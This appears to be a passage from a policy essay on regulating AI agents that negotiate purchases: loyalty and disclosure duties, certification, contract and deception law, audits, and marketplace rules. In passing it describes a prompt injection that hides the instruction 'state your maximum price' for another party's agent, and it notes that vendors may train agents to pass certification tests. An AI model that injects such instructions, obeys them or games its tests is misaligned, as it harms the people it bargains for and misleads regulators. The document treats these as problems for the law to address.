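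Lawyers and brokers owe their clients a duty of loyalty. US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent can't owe such a duty. A legislature would have to place the duty on the vendor or on a firm that builds a consumer service on the vendor's model.

The simplest duty would stop the agent's supplier from profiting at the user's expense. Suppose two equally good bikes cost $80 and $85, and the seller of the $85 bike pays the supplier $3 for each sale. A duty of loyalty would require the agent to choose the $80 bike, while a disclosure rule would allow it to choose the $85 bike as long as the user knew about the $3.

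US securities brokers owe a more specific duty called *best execution*. A rule from FINRA, the industry's own regulator, requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a security, so that the customer's price is as favorable as conditions allow. Investigators can check this fairly easily for a share with prices quoted all day. A used bike has no such price, so a deal at $80 could mean that the agent was soft or that the owner was stubborn.

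A regulator could get around this by examining what the agent did, including whether it looked at similar bikes, kept the buyer's $100 limit private and refused offers above it. The regulator could also compare the supplier's average results over thousands of deals with those of a reference agent. Anthropic re-ran its book market dozens of times with different models and instructions. An investigator who had both agents' settings could rerun a disputed sale in the same way, which would be impossible with human brokers. If a reference agent paid about $65 in most of the reruns, the buyer would have good evidence that hers had done badly. She could rarely rerun the sale herself, because she would need the seller's prompt.

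### Telling people what represents them

Disclosure is the lightest of these duties, and it addresses a problem seen in Project Deal, where participants didn't notice when a weaker model represented them. Regulators could require suppliers to name the model behind an agent, say when they switch to a cheaper one, and report who else pays them for the agent's choices. US brokers already publish reports on where they send customers' orders and what they receive in return.

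Regulators could model the wording of a disclosure on New York's rule, which requires sellers that set prices with customers' personal data to state: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The rule survived a free-speech challenge by a retail trade association, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*.

People often ignore such notices, and few users know whether one model bargains better than another. But journalists, consumer groups and rival suppliers also read the notices and can use them to compare models. The supplier should tell the principal which model she is using, but has no general reason to tell the other side. If a seller learned which model the buyer uses, his agent could exploit that model's habits.

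Certification would spare users from having to compare agents themselves. A certifier should probably test whether an agent understands its client before testing how well it haggles, since the book market fell short mostly because agents didn't know enough about their clients. To test understanding, the certifier could have volunteers brief an agent and then privately rank their real options. It could let agents with low scores search and recommend, but require them to ask before buying.

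A vendor may train its agent to pass the test, and a good score in bargaining over books is weak evidence that the agent will bargain well for a home buyer. The certifier could reduce both problems by changing the test items and granting certificates for particular tasks. It could also give credit to an agent that recognizes when it doesn't know enough and asks another question, which would be better for the client than a confident guess.

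Consumer regulators have started with existing law. In guidance issued in 2026, the CMA told businesses that consumer law makes them responsible for what their AI agents do, just as they are for their employees, even if another company supplied the agent. In related work on agentic AI and consumers, the CMA also considers agents that act for consumers, including the risk that they will serve their supplier's commercial interests. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide consumer cases itself and fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A supplier that advertised an agent as working only for the user while taking the $3 would be an obvious target for enforcement.

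The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could go further. It is meant to address manipulative design, unfair personalization and other problems that existing consumer directives only partly cover. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the existing directives will govern AI agents for some time. Those directives would make hidden payments hard to defend, but they don't set a standard for how well an agent must bargain.

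### When one program deceives another

Two agents can make a binding contract without any human reading it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, expressly allows this. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which other countries can copy but which has no legal force until a country enacts it.

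Under the Model Law, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract just because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties agree on who answers for a system's actions, those actions count as the actions of the person who uses the system. So the buyer can't escape a deal at $95 by saying her agent made it. Terms that make users liable for what their agents do may settle whether the user or the vendor bears a loss, but they don't take away the seller's rights.

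The Model Law would also bar the seller from relying on an action by the buyer's agent if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. This would help a buyer whose agent misplaced a decimal point and agreed to pay $1,000. It would not help if the agent agreed to pay $95, because the buyer could reasonably have expected a bargain that bad.

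Deciding what a seller knew is harder if his agent made the deal while he was asleep. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020, in a dispute between the trading firm B2C2 and the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine. After a fault at the exchange, B2C2's program sold a currency to other traders' accounts at about 250 times its market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake, and ruled against the exchange.

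That approach works less well for a language model, because no programmer chooses its prices in advance. A court could instead look at the agent's records. If the seller's agent had noted that $1,000 was obviously an error and accepted anyway, the court could reasonably treat the seller as if he had known. But this would favor sellers whose agents keep no records, unless the law also required agents to keep them.

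Deception law raises a similar problem, because it usually depends on whether a statement would mislead a person. England's Fraud Act 2006 solves this by covering false statements made to a machine, with or without a human involved. Under the US Federal Trade Commission Act, a regulator would have to argue that a seller who lies to a consumer's agent misleads the consumer through it. That argument should succeed in ordinary cases, since the lie leads the agent to spend the consumer's money.

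Prompt injection is harder to call deceptive, because a hidden instruction to "state your maximum price" isn't false. The same US statute also prohibits unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A buyer can't avoid text she never sees, but a specific ban on trying to take control of another party's agent would still be clearer.

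Rules on unfair contract terms offer limited help. An EU directive lets courts strike out unfair standard terms in consumer contracts, but not terms that the parties negotiated individually. If a consumer's agent exchanged forty messages about a warranty, the shop might argue that the warranty was negotiated and therefore not protected by the directive. The UK's Consumer Rights Act avoids this problem by covering negotiated terms too. Neither law normally lets a court review the price if the contract states it clearly. Neither applies to a bike sale between two private individuals, where the buyer would have to rely on the ordinary law of misrepresentation.

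### Minimum standards of conduct

Regulators could set a conduct standard for every negotiating agent, whether or not the counterpart is a consumer. It might bar agents from making false statements of fact or attempting prompt injection, and require them to honor completed deals and keep a record of the negotiation. An agent could still open at $50 and refuse to reveal the buyer's limit.

Abuse can be hard to separate from firmness. A false deadline, for example, could be called a lie or a negotiating position. A standard would work best if it covered claims that an investigator can check. The investigator could read the agent's instructions to see whether its principal set a Friday deadline, and the record to see whether another buyer really offered $55. Regulators would do better to leave vaguer tactics, such as repeating a demand many times, to platforms and the market.

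Small developers would find such duties harder to meet than large vendors would, which is a reason to keep the standard short. Agents from abroad might ignore the duties, but most agents need a payment service or marketplace to complete a deal, and regulators can require those companies to turn away suppliers that repeatedly break the rules.

### Auditing how an agent bargains

An auditor should test an agent as both buyer and seller and against several vendors' models, as Liang and Xu did, because one overall score can hide that an agent is tough as a buyer but soft as a seller. The tests should also include buyer-seller pairs with little or nothing to gain from a deal.

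Such an audit need not be expensive. Suppose prices for the same bike have a standard deviation of $15 across negotiations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $3 difference between two agents at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 390 negotiations with each agent. Repeating this test for every combination of two roles, five counterparts and two sizes of surplus takes 20 times as many, or about 7,800 negotiations per agent. At $1 per negotiation, the audit would cost about $7,800 per agent, which a regulator or vendor could afford but is too much for someone buying a bike.

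Auditors have to test an agent on its own and also run copies of it as rival sellers to see what customers pay. In its work on groups of agents, Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results overall. For example, an agent that dislikes price wars may look sensible against a fixed opponent but still produce an $82 price when both shops use it.

By the time auditors publish their results, the vendor may have updated the model. Some users' prompts will also make the agent bargain differently than it did in the tests. Auditors can repeat the tests automatically after each update, using the product's default settings because most people will use those. Regulators could also send test buyers into live markets.

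If a regulator published a ranking of agents by how much surplus they won, it would show every principal which agent was hardest, and could start the arms race it wanted to prevent. It could instead publish each agent's rates of false statements, failed negotiations and loss-making contracts, but report its price performance only as meeting or missing a minimum. Users would then learn less than from a full ranking. The regulator has to decide whether protecting people from very weak agents matters more than helping them find the toughest one.

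### A capable basic agent for everyone

Stronger agents may go mainly to people who can pay, so a government could guarantee everyone a competent one. The EU already gives consumers a similar right to a basic payment account. Certified suppliers could offer a free or cheap agent for negotiating housing, wages and large bills, and regulators could use an audit to set the minimum quality.

Taxpayers might object that publicly funded AI agents use public money to transfer money between private parties. If a tenant's free agent lowers her rent by $5 a month, the landlord loses $5 and society gains nothing. Many supporters would see that transfer as the purpose, because the landlord probably already has an agent. Free agents would also create value where people would otherwise not negotiate, or would sign contracts that left them worse off.

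Another weakness of a single public agent is that sellers would know millions of people used it and could train their own agents against it. This would be harder to do if several certified suppliers provided agents, but the scheme would also be more complicated to supervise.

### Rules at the marketplace door

Marketplaces and payment companies can enforce some rules faster than a court. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Visa, BILL, Billtrust and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys were piloting "know-your-agent" controls. The immediate purpose is to stop payment fraud, but reliable identification would also make it harder for an agent to cheat and return under a new name.

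*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, describes how such a check could work. The service first verifies the digital signature of the company that runs the agent. It then checks that the user's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired. Finally, it applies its own rules, such as a spending cap or a requirement that the user confirm again. If all three checks pass, the service carries out the action and sends the user a receipt.

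In a negotiation, the second check must not reveal the buyer's spending limit to the seller. Loosemore's permissions state what the agent may do, how much it may spend and until when, so the bike's seller would see the buyer's $100 limit if he could read the permission. A payment company could keep the permission and confirm only that an agreed price is within the limit. It should answer only after both sides have signed, or a seller's agent could find the limit by asking about $70, then $80, then $90.

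Some agents work through a user's ordinary browser, and a website may be unable to tell them from the user. Loosemore therefore puts equal weight on safeguards that protect people whether a person or an agent is clicking, including a way to undo the result. European consumers can already withdraw from most online purchases from a business within 14 days. This right limits the damage from a careless agent, but an agent could also abuse it by reserving several bikes, haggling further and canceling all but one.

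Marketplaces may not write fair rules unless someone requires them to. A site that earns a percentage of each sale gains from higher prices, and one that offers its own agent could use security as an excuse to exclude competing agents. A regulator could require sites to publish their rules, give reasons for each exclusion and offer a way to appeal. A site could still remove an agent for attempting prompt injection, but not just for refusing to go above $50.

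### Softer by agreement, harder by law

If hard agents waste deals, an agreement among vendors to make their agents softer might help people who haggle, but it could also raise prices in shops, which use the same models to set prices. When two haggling agents have equal concern for each other, the price of the bike stays at $70 and some sales may be saved. In the earlier example of two shops, agents that count a dollar of the rival's profit as 25 cents raise the price from $61 to $64. Customers then buy 120 bikes a week instead of 126 and pay $360 more for those 120 than they would have at the old price.

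Such an agreement could also be illegal. Vendors compete partly on how well their agents bargain for users, and the agreement would limit that competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding led to unsafe work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

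Vendors have safer options. Each can decide on its own how considerate its agents will be. Vendors can probably also develop a common standard against lying and prompt injection, if it is open to all and leaves them free to compete on the prices their agents negotiate. Alternatively, a legislature can set the limit, so that competitors don't have to agree on one.

A legal duty to get the best deal for each principal would have the opposite effect. In the earlier market where two hard agents close 60% of their deals, a vendor that took the duty literally would have to supply everybody with hard agents, because hard agents always earn more than nice ones. Each principal would then average $18 instead of $30. The duty might also forbid an agent to reveal its principal's limit, even when both sides would gain if both revealed their limits.

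Letting principals consent to a gentler agent solves only part of the problem. Someone who wants to treat a neighbor well can say so, but a principal who cares about money still does better with a hard agent. To change that, a rule has to bind both sides, as the rules against lying bind the lawyers on both sides of a case.

A marketplace could require each agent to submit a sealed final price before it walks away, and complete the sale at the midpoint if the two prices overlap. Each agent would remain loyal to its principal and could still shade its price. If both agents shaded their prices as in the split-the-difference game, the bike would sell for $63.33 instead of going unsold. Agents might put less effort into negotiating because they could wait for the sealed round, and some small trades would still fail. But if the rule raised the share of deals that hard agents close from 60% to 90%,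 each principal's average would rise from $18 to $27.

A duty of loyalty to shops could keep prices higher for consumers, because an agent that serves its shop well may avoid price wars to protect the shop's profits. Legislators could therefore limit the duty to agents that represent consumers and leave sellers' agents to competition law.
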